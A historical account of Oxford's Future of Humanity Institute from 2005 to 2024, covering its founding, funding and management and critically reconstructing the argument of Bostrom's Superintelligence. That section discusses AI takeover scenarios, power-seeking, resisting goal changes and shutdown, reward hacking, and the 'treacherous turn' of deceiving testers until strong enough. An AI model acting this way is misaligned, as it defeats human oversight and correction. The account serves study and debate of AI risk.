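# Nick Bostrom as founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024

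## The founding of the institute and its first decade

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term future, especially how it could go permanently wrong. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. It began with Bostrom and three researchers and had around 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. Most people who know of FHI now associate it with artificial intelligence, largely because of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2005, though, AI was a minor part of its agenda, which focused far more on human enhancement.

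### Bostrom in 2005 and the idea of existential risk

Bostrom had trained in an unusual range of fields. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) lists a first degree at Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, then postgraduate study in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In 1998 he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, a body for people who want technology to extend human lifespans and abilities far beyond present limits. He was not yet a senior academic, and had spent the two years before 2005 as a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a submission to the national research assessment.

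The institute's central concept, existential risk, comes from *Existential Risks*, a March 2002 paper that Bostrom wrote at Yale before the institute was founded. The paper sorts risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humanity and its successors. Its intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if they die or suffer irreversible damage that radically shrinks the life they can hope for. Car theft, for example, is a personal and endurable risk, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The paper defines them as risks whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...".

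The wording is broader than "human extinction" in more than one way. It covers intelligent life that began on Earth, so it would not in itself be a disaster if our descendants turned into something other than *Homo sapiens*. Whether something counts as a risk also depends on the best judgement available at the time. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because there was some concern beforehand that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

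An asteroid impact would meet the first half of the definition if it killed everyone. Bostrom estimates that the asteroid would have to be more than 1 km across, and probably 3 to 10 km, to do this, and that one of at least 1 km hits the Earth about every half a million years. He calls sudden extinctions of this kind "bangs".

The second half covers cases in which people survive. Suppose a religious or ecological movement comes to rule the world, stops technological progress, and has surveillance or mind control good enough to make revolt hopeless. Billions of people might go on living, some quite contentedly, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom still counts this as an existential disaster, a "crunch", because humanity never develops further.

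That verdict depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be. Bostrom defines a crunch as the permanent failure to reach "posthumanity", which is a transhumanist's idea of where the species should go. A reader who sees no great loss in staying human may object to the dictatorship on different grounds. Another of his categories, the "shriek", covers futures in which humanity reaches posthumanity but realises only a small part of what would have been desirable. Bostrom acknowledged in the 2002 paper that nobody can identify a shriek without first settling what is desirable, and he left that question open. He also noted that if the interests of people alive at the time mattered most, a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later could count as an existential disaster, since almost all of them would probably have died before it came.

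*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay published by IEET, a think tank that Bostrom co-founded, objects instead that "terminal" ends up covering things that people survive, whereas "existential risk" more often refers to extinction alone. This is a fair point about usage, but a definition limited to extinction would leave out the permanent dictatorship, and it is hard to see why someone worried about losing the future should ignore that possibility.

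A catastrophe is existential only if humanity could never recover from it, however many people it kills. The 2002 paper classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that ruled the planet for a decade, as endurable because humanity as a whole could eventually recover. The website that the Future of Humanity Institute later built for a conference on the subject lists the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and both world wars among past global catastrophes, and humanity recovered from all of them. Future catastrophes are harder to classify because someone has to forecast whether humanity would recover. The survivors of an all-out nuclear war might rebuild, but the war would be existential if they never could because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and ores that a primitive society can reach.

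The paper makes a case for full-time work on existential risks. Humanity cannot learn to handle existential disasters by trial and error, because it would not get a second chance. Markets are also likely to spend too little on prevention, since everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic research existed.

### James Martin's gift

The money came from James Martin, a British-born computing entrepreneur who had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made a fortune from books, lectures and consulting. In June 2005 he endowed the James Martin 21st Century School to fund research on the century's large problems. Garner (2005), in *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*, traced the plan to a meeting in Bermuda about three years earlier between Martin and John Hood, who later became Oxford's vice-chancellor.

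Ough puts the gift at more than £70 million and calls it the biggest in Oxford's history up to then. Reports from the time put it at £60 million, including The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* and Guinnessy's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005), which also gave the sum as $100 million. Exchange rates probably explain the difference, since the pound had fallen by 2009, when the environmental news site edie converted the same $100 million to £71 million.

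Only a small part of this went to Bostrom. The endowment was expected to yield about £3 million a year for the entire School. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes the School as a small central hub with a changing set of research institutes around it, nearly all funded for three years on the basis of a project outline. FHI's seed grant fitted this pattern and would pay a few people for three years.

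Bostrom had heard of Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. Oxford liked to seat its donors beside interesting academics, and in a story that Ough presents as institute lore, Bostrom won Martin over at one such dinner by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when and denies that there was any single turning point. Martin may not have needed much persuading. When he announced the gift, he spoke of problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself".

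### Between the School and the Faculty

FHI belonged to both the James Martin School and the Faculty of Philosophy. The School provided its first money and a sympathetic setting. It had no central building (a press officer told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way") and existed to get researchers out of their departments. The fullest account of the arrangement is Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, was one of Bostrom's first hires and stayed to the end. He warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased. According to Sandberg, FHI's job within the School was to look ahead for long-term issues that cut across the other institutes' topics. The School pressed its researchers to explain how their findings could change anything in the world.

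Members of the Faculty also sat on the panels that appointed researchers, and they expected candidates whose work philosophers and other academics could recognise. Sandberg's own interview took place in a Faculty seminar room. FHI worked alongside the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003, in small offices in Littlegate House. These arrangements seem to have caused no serious trouble in the early years. But the Faculty's authority over the institute was permanent, unlike the School's funding, and this mattered a good deal when the institute and the Faculty later fell out.

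Bostrom tried to shield the staff from the university's ordinary demands. Ough writes that they had temporary contracts and an ugly building but did not have to teach.

### Three researchers and their grants

The Future of Humanity Institute's first web page listed four programmes. One dealt with global catastrophic risks. Two dealt with human enhancement, covering how to improve cognition, mood and healthy lifespan, and what people thought of the ethics of doing so. The last dealt with the effects of future technologies such as artificial intelligence and molecular manufacturing.

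FHI's first major project was part of ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. According to the project's CORDIS record, a coordinator in Bristol led the consortium, which studied cognition, mood, sports performance and life extension. FHI and the Uehiro Centre took cognition. Sandberg is open that the staff delivered the outputs agreed with the EU and used the security of the grant to pursue questions they cared about more.

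The institute's early work included whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer in enough detail that the copy would think as the original did. A workshop in 2007 led to a roadmap the next year, in which Sandberg and Bostrom set out the technical advances this would require. The institute also studied global catastrophes. In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, a research associate of the institute, edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection with chapters on asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism, nanotechnology and AI. A conference of the same name met in Oxford from 17 to 20 July. The speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on the dangers of AI, and the guests included the head of a foundation against nuclear proliferation and the founders of a centre for responsible nanotechnology. Sandberg regards the meeting as a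 milestone in forming an academic community from people who had been working on separate threats.

Some of the most durable early work was about method: how can anyone estimate the chance of an event that has never happened? Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, wrote a paper on this with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg in 2010. Suppose that a safety report puts the odds of a disaster at one in a billion. Write X for the disaster and A for the report's argument being sound. The probability that matters is

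P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. If one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster given a mistake is one in a million, then the possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of one in a billion. That is as large as the report's entire estimate, and a more pessimistic guess would make it much larger. Ord and colleagues applied the point to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the planet, and found the existing safety analyses somewhat flawed. In another paper of 2010, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record. Observers exist only where no recent catastrophe has wiped out their ancestors, so the past they can see contains too few of the worst events, and a risk estimate based on it will be too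 low.

Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, a large output for such a small group. Sandberg concedes that the institute produced some of this work to satisfy grants. Academic funders like topics that have prestige, a track record and a clear place in one discipline, and FHI's topics had none of these. So the institute applied for the grants that were available, promised outputs that fitted them, and then had to produce those outputs. Sandberg quotes a commenter on the web forum LessWrong who complained that "we have to chase academic funding pots" and worried about a vicious circle in which private donors notice the less relevant work and take it as a reason not to give.

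That comment was partly an appeal for donations, and the complaint fits some of the work better than the rest. ENHANCE was consistent with the institute's purpose, since half of the programmes on FHI's first web page were about enhancement and its director was a prominent transhumanist. Around 2010 the staff concluded that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI, and most of them moved on from it.

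The partnership with Amlin, a reinsurance company, is a better example of funding determining what FHI studied. Bostrom had advised Amlin in 2010, and according to Oxford, the company was so impressed that it put £900,000 into joint research. Insurers rely on the same few imperfect catastrophe models, so an error in one model could hurt many firms at once, much as shared mistakes had in the financial crisis. In 2015 the collaboration produced a scoring system for this kind of systemic risk. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI handed it on to another Oxford institute.

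### The finances before the large grants

According to Sandberg's history, the School's original grant, with its extensions, came to £1.3 million. Spread evenly over 2006 to 2012, that is less than £200,000 a year, which explains the size of the staff. In 2011 FHI won a second round of funding from the School for a programme on the impacts of future technology. The programme's best-known product was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Amlin and private donors supplied the rest of the institute's money.

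| Source | Period | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, original grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.30m | 31% |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.20m | 29% |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.90m | 22% |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76m | 18% |
| Total | | £4.16m | 100% |

The two School grants total £2.5 million, or 60% of the total funding. Amlin's 22% and the donors' 18% both round to 20%, which is how Sandberg arrives at a 60/20/20 split for 2005 to 2016. He also mentions a private donor's £225,000 supplement to the technology programme, but doesn't make clear whether the £760,000 includes it. Counting it separately would change the shares to about 57%, 21% and 22%, which still round to 60/20/20.

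More importantly, the split leaves out the EU's money for ENHANCE and, although its dates run to 2016, the research grants that FHI began to win in 2015. It therefore covers the institute's core backers rather than all of its income. Even so, the institute clearly depended on one source, and Oxford's own web pages give different dates for when that funding ended. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of direct funding to 2012, while Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) dates the end of the School's funding to 2015. Sandberg's dates suggest a partial explanation, in which the institute's original grant ran out in 2012 and School money continued through the technology programme until 2014, but the remaining year is unexplained.

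## The turn to AI risk and the argument of Superintelligence

By 2010, as the work on human enhancement wound down, AI was one of the dangers that most worried FHI's staff, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. That changed with a book on existential risk in general, which Bostrom began writing in 2009. Its chapter on AI kept growing. Sandberg recalls that the problem of superintelligent systems, especially ones that could improve themselves, was much deeper than the institute had expected. The chapter became a research project and then a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in 2014.

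FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. An early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated there, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers soon afterwards, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Armstrong had already written a 2010 technical report, included in FHI's *Archived Papers*, on "utility indifference", a way of making an AI indifferent to certain facts about the world. A study group at the institute discussed Bostrom's drafts and produced its own papers.

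*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it publicly, Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and Musk soon became a donor. Sam Altman, then newly in charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk.

### The argument in six premises

Bostrom never sets the argument out as a list, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* complains that the book often leaves its conclusions implicit. Critics have made their own reconstructions. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from seven propositions, while Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make do with two. Six premises cover most of the ground:

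1. Machine superintelligence is feasible.
2. The "takeoff", meaning the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, may be fast.
3. One project may therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.
4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
5. Agents with very different final goals would share some means to them, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources (instrumental convergence).
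6. Human goals are hard to specify, and good behaviour in testing may not last, because an AI could behave well while weak and turn on people once it was strong enough (the treacherous turn).

If all six premises hold, the first superintelligence could impose its goals on the world, those goals would probably not be ours, and it would have reasons to take resources that people need and to stop people from interfering. Bostrom concludes that an existential catastrophe is plausibly the default outcome, and he spends much of the rest of the book on ways to avoid it. The premises also depend on one another. For example, a slow takeoff would make a decisive lead harder to get and give people more chances to notice and correct a badly chosen goal.

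### Feasibility and the expert survey

Bostrom considers several routes to superintelligence, including AI software, whole brain emulation and genetic enhancement, and his argument requires only one of them to work. He expects machines to eventually surpass biological brains because people can copy and edit software, and can expand a computer's memory and processing power in ways they can't expand a brain's.

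Bostrom based his discussion of when human-level AI might arrive partly on a survey he ran in 2012 and 2013 with Vincent Müller, a philosopher who also worked on FHI's AI conferences. They published it as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They asked when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

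The sample did not represent the field well. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from participants in conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, who presumably attended because they took the subject seriously. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and only 29 answered, though the medians for that group were similar, at 2050 and 2070. The survey predates large language models, and later surveys have generally produced earlier dates, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

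Most of the philosophical criticism no longer targets the feasibility of human-level machine intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes Bostrom's account of what would happen next.

### How fast a takeoff could be

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. His own survey provided little support for this view, since the median respondent saw only a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving within two years of human-level AI.

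His argument rests on a formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

I is the system's intelligence, O (optimization power) is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, and R (recalcitrance) is how much of that effort each further unit of improvement takes. Much depends on what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. As the system becomes more intelligent after that point, it contributes more to its own improvement.

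Suppose the outside researchers and the system each contribute one unit of effort at the start. If the outside effort stays constant while the system's effort grows with its intelligence, I, then the total effort is O = 1 + I.

If recalcitrance is a constant k, then dI/dt = (1 + I)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially as I = 2e^(t/k) − 1. If instead recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = k/I, then dI/dt = I(1 + I)/k. The solution is then I = e^(t/k)/(2 − e^(t/k)), which grows faster than any exponential. Its denominator reaches zero at t = k ln 2, where the formula gives infinite intelligence. No real system could reach that point, but its intelligence could rise a long way before physical limits stopped it.

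Bostrom based the case of falling recalcitrance on the record of hardware and software, which he interpreted as capability doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. That makes k about 26 months. The table uses the same k for both cases and for a third in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence doubles after | Level after 18 months (start = 1) | Grows a thousandfold after |
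|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (R = k/I) | 7.5 months | no finite limit | just under 18 months |
| Constant (R = k) | 10.5 months | 3 | about 13 years |
| Rising (R = kI) | 15 months | 2.1 | about 2,100 years |

The first row matches the figures Thorstad reports from Bostrom's example. The three cases look fairly alike for the first year, then differ enormously. So the feedback loop alone does not produce a takeoff lasting months. The speed also depends on how hard each further improvement is to find, which nobody has measured for a system beyond human level.

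Benthall worked out the case in which recalcitrance rises, where growth becomes linear and no explosion happens. He wrongly says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance; the book expects diminishing returns on several routes. But Bostrom does expect recalcitrance to be low around human level, for reasons such as the ease of buying more hardware, or the chance that a new AI could quickly read everything on the internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of the book, asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have done most of that reading before it reached human level. Later events support the objection, since developers trained large language models on much of the internet long before the models could match a human professional, so that gain was no longer available at human level.

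Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement is mostly about recalcitrance too. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so the industry had to keep adding money and labour. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Thorstad also doubts the 18-month doubling. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and if intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over that period. On measures such as chess ratings and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains.

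In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author reply by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also model the conditions under which growth in machine learning would be explosive, and find evidence that such growth is plausible. One disputed assumption is that a thousand copies of an AI researcher do about a thousand times the work of one. A reader objected that the copies would share blind spots. The co-author answered that a company hiring a thousand people must settle for weaker and weaker candidates, whereas every copy is as good as the first. Both points seem right, and which matters more is an empirical question.

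### One project ahead of everyone else

The third premise follows from the second because a lead matters more when the takeoff is fast. If a takeoff lasts a week, a project three months ahead of its nearest rival will have a superintelligence before any rival's takeoff begins. The same lead gives little advantage in a takeoff that lasts twenty years, because rivals can copy, buy or steal what they lack.

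Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, Google's own work would speed up by only 0.05%. A project can outpace the rest of the world by its own efforts only if it supplies most of its own inputs, and ordinary companies supply far less than that.

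Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, raised a different objection from inside FHI. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* questions whether there would be a single superintelligent agent. Companies mostly want particular jobs done, and they can build a separate AI service for each, including the jobs involved in developing better AI. Together, these services could reach superintelligent performance without any one system having its own goals for the world. Sandberg thinks the report, written just before the rise of large language models, anticipated many later developments.

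The main reply is economic. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model is not much of an agent by itself, but that people can easily build it into a system that makes and carries out plans. They have strong reasons to do so, because such a system can replace human labour. This has largely happened. Drexler was right that superintelligence need not be an agent, but this offers little protection if customers keep asking for agents.

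### Can any mind have any goal?

Bostrom's best-known illustration of orthogonality is older than both the book and FHI. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" and which would fight any attempt to change it. It could harm people without hating them, because they are made of, and depend on, matter that it could turn into paperclips. Greater intelligence would make it better at this without giving it any reason to stop. The same paper also describes a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to rebel. Orthogonality allows both, so it implies that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't show that a bad goal is likely.

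Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis in one sense of "intelligence" but argue that this sense does not support Bostrom's case for AI risk. When he defends orthogonality, "intelligence" means skill at finding means to a given end. When he describes superintelligence escaping human control, it means something like human intelligence, only far greater and across every domain. But people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. If a superintelligence can do the same, orthogonality needs a new defence. If it cannot, it resembles a chess program, and Müller and Cannon ask how it could threaten anyone outside its game.

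This shows that Bostrom's wording shifts in meaning, but his argument can still hold. An agent that reflects on its goals has to judge them by some standard, and a paperclip maximizer would judge them by how many paperclips they would produce. It might understand human ethics without being motivated by it. People who revise their goals usually do so because something else they care about conflicts with them. Müller and Cannon would need to show that general intelligence brings such competing concerns with it, at least in most cases, and the fact that humans have them is weak evidence about minds with a different origin. Anyone who thinks that moral truths motivate every sufficiently rational being will disagree, and AI research has not settled that old dispute in ethics.

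### Would most agents seek power?

Bostrom lists five things that would help with almost any final goal: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. Later writers tend to group these under "power", and several have tried to prove that agents would seek it.

In a simple example of the idea, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and choose between two other outcomes. If nothing is known about its goals, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it prefers to stay on is two in three. If staying on offered ninety-nine outcomes, the chance would be 99%. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version for agents that collect rewards as they move through a finite set of states. Whatever one believes about the rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them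 among the states favour the path with more options as favour the path with fewer.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this falls far short of catastrophe. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they care about other things too. Bostrom's argument requires agents that would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, while Turner's theorem is about keeping options open. Thorstad also questions the theorem's reliance on counting states. Suppose that engineers replace the single "off" state with a thousand harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep. By the same reasoning, nearly all agents would now choose to count sheep. That seems absurd, which suggests that the number of states is a poor guide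 to what a real agent would want. Developers also do not choose an AI's goals at random.

Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He drops Turner's assumption about rewards and considers any agent that maximizes expected utility over a finite set of outcomes. He finds that power is a convergent goal, but that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about what the agent wants. For example, training as a mathematician and training as a politician each provide some options that the other does not. The uncertainty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about its favourite. So the thesis is not very informative about everyday choices, and is most informative about an agent within reach of a decisive strategic advantage, the case Bostrom had in mind. The fifth premise therefore depends more on the third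 than the book suggests.

### Specifying goals and trusting tests

The last premise starts from the difficulty of saying what we want. One of the book's imagined machines is told to make people smile and paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. Real systems have done milder things of this kind. Thorstad describes one that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's top, and it learned to stand the red block on its end.

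Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems with crude rewards. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Language models do grasp what people mean, which many readers of Bostrom's examples would not have expected. But Bostrom had allowed for this. The machine in his smiling-face example may know that its programmers meant something else and still pursue smiles, because smiles are its goal. Answering Bostrom requires showing that a system acts on its understanding when it matters, and a single conversation cannot show that.

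If Bostrom is right, a long run of good behaviour cannot show that an AI is safe. A weak AI with bad goals that understood its position would cooperate, because misbehaving would get it retrained or shut down. It would go on passing tests until it no longer needed to. Testing would then be least reliable for the most capable systems, where people would most want to rely on it. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the first AI to attempt such a deception would be good at it. If clumsier systems tried first, their developers would catch some of them and be warned.

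## Money, management and closure, 2015–2024

The success of *Superintelligence* greatly improved the institute's finances. In 2014 FHI was funded by grants from the Martin School, an insurer and a few private donors. By 2018 it had been promised the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. It never spent much of that money, because the Faculty froze its hiring from 2020.

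### Elon Musk's $10 million

Elon Musk's money reached FHI indirectly, although people often describe him as a donor to the institute and The Guardian's headline on its closure called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher". In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). FLI offered about $6 million of it in a first competition and kept the other $4 million for later. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

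Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. FLI also had to distribute Musk's $6 million evenly over three years, so it could not have used all of it if it funded any projects lasting only one or two.

The competition's largest grant was £1 million, or about $1.5 million, for a joint centre run by FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Oxford predicted in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that this would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI, which indicates how small the field still was. Two FHI researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, won separate grants, according to the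 Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015).

Sandberg puts the total for FHI's researchers at $1.8 million. That is only about $0.3 million more than the joint centre's whole grant, so it probably includes money that FHI shared with Cambridge. Musk supplied roughly five-sixths of the competition's funds, so his proportional share of FHI's $1.8 million would be about $1.5 million, or 15% of what he gave to FLI.

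FHI also won €2 million from the European Research Council for a project on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty. The project's aim was to find something better than the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold back from actions that might do serious harm. The grant was worth more than FLI's but attracted far less attention.

### Open Philanthropy's awards

By early 2017 FHI was taking in and spending about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived irregularly. That March, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced £1,620,452 in general support. FHI planned to add £1 million of it to its unrestricted reserves, which stood at about £327,000, and to spend the rest on junior staff. With a year's spending in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting for a grant decision.

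In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger award of up to £13,428,434 over three years for work on AI risk, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's name for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects. The full amount would have been about £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's recent annual spending.

According to the Oxford Martin School, £6 million of the grant was committed up front and the rest was for recruiting staff. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810, roughly £9–10 million at the exchange rates of those years, or about 70% of the grant's maximum. The remainder was still conditional on successful hiring. FHI spent less than the committed amount. Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent, but gives no figure.

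Open Philanthropy lists eight awards to FHI in all:

| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Work on global catastrophic risks (the 2018 award) | $12,250,810 |
| Research scholars programmes (2021) | $3,121,861 |
| General support (2017) | $1,995,425 |
| Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| New doctoral positions | $939,263 |
| Administrative and operational support | $400,000 |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness (2016) | $115,652 |
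| Economist survey | $30,000 |
| Total | $20,439,235 |

The total is more than ten times what FHI's researchers received through FLI, so the description "the institute's backer" fits Open Philanthropy much better than Musk. But the table lists awards, so it is a poor guide to spending. The second-largest award, for example, was for research scholars in 2021, when FHI was already under a hiring freeze. Open Philanthropy also gave a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, £1.5 million for offices that FHI shared with like-minded organisations.

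### Forty people

FHI used the money to let researchers start their own teams, including one on biological risks. The Research Scholars Programme, which Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. FHI also began funding doctoral students across Oxford.

The largest team worked on AI governance. It worked from the premise that solving the technical problem of AI safety might not be enough, since people would still have to make sure that developers built and used AI safely. Allan Dafoe set the team up in 2017 and published its research agenda the next year. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI capabilities that challenged common beliefs about the country's race with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" to share the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with a few companies.

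At its peak the institute had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, and research meetings were standing room only. In 2021 the governance team left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty's administration.

FHI influenced the AI industry partly through people who later left the institute. Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its output, and later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. FHI can take credit for employing him early, but little for the method. It has a stronger claim to credit for a widely used test of whether language models give true answers, which Owain Evans developed with two of the institute's research scholars.

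### Bostrom as a manager

Bostrom thought a manager should find exceptional people and leave them alone. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that he compared his researchers to jewels and said he wanted an organisation around them with as few distractions as possible. FHI held very few planning meetings, and over time it put less pressure on staff to publish in the usual academic ways.

Bostrom also protected his own time. Tanya Singh, who held senior operations jobs at FHI for five years and was at times his assistant, recalled knocking on his office door only seven or eight times.

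The freedom came with little job security. New staff got contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that about 30% received an extension. He defends this practice, arguing that because firing anyone at Oxford is practically impossible, short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates. But they also meant that FHI had to keep hiring to stay the same size. If 40 people were on such contracts and FHI could replace nobody, a 30% extension rate would leave 12 after one round of renewals and about four after two.

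In a 2017 assessment, Open Philanthropy called Bostrom a particularly original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. It worried that FHI's junior researchers worked without much guidance, though it added that Bostrom's use of his time was a deliberate choice and not necessarily unreasonable. It also worried that extra money might achieve progressively less, because much of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom, whose own work was already funded. FHI's staff reviewed the assessment before publication. One of the largest parts of the 2018 award paid for a training programme led by someone other than Bostrom, which partly addressed the concern about guidance.

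That person resigned three years later. In an August 2021 letter, which Ough has read, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. Cotton-Barratt sent the letter to colleagues and some allies of FHI, and someone else passed it to the Faculty. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

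Sandberg, who was loyal to the institute, concedes much of this. "We did not invest enough in university politics", he writes, and he says FHI made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford. It also kept the informal structure of a small group for too long.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, was harsher, telling Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and that Bostrom, whose leadership she called "autocratic", had overridden signs of trouble. She considered stubbornness useful in a philosopher but risky in the head of an institute that has to survive politically.

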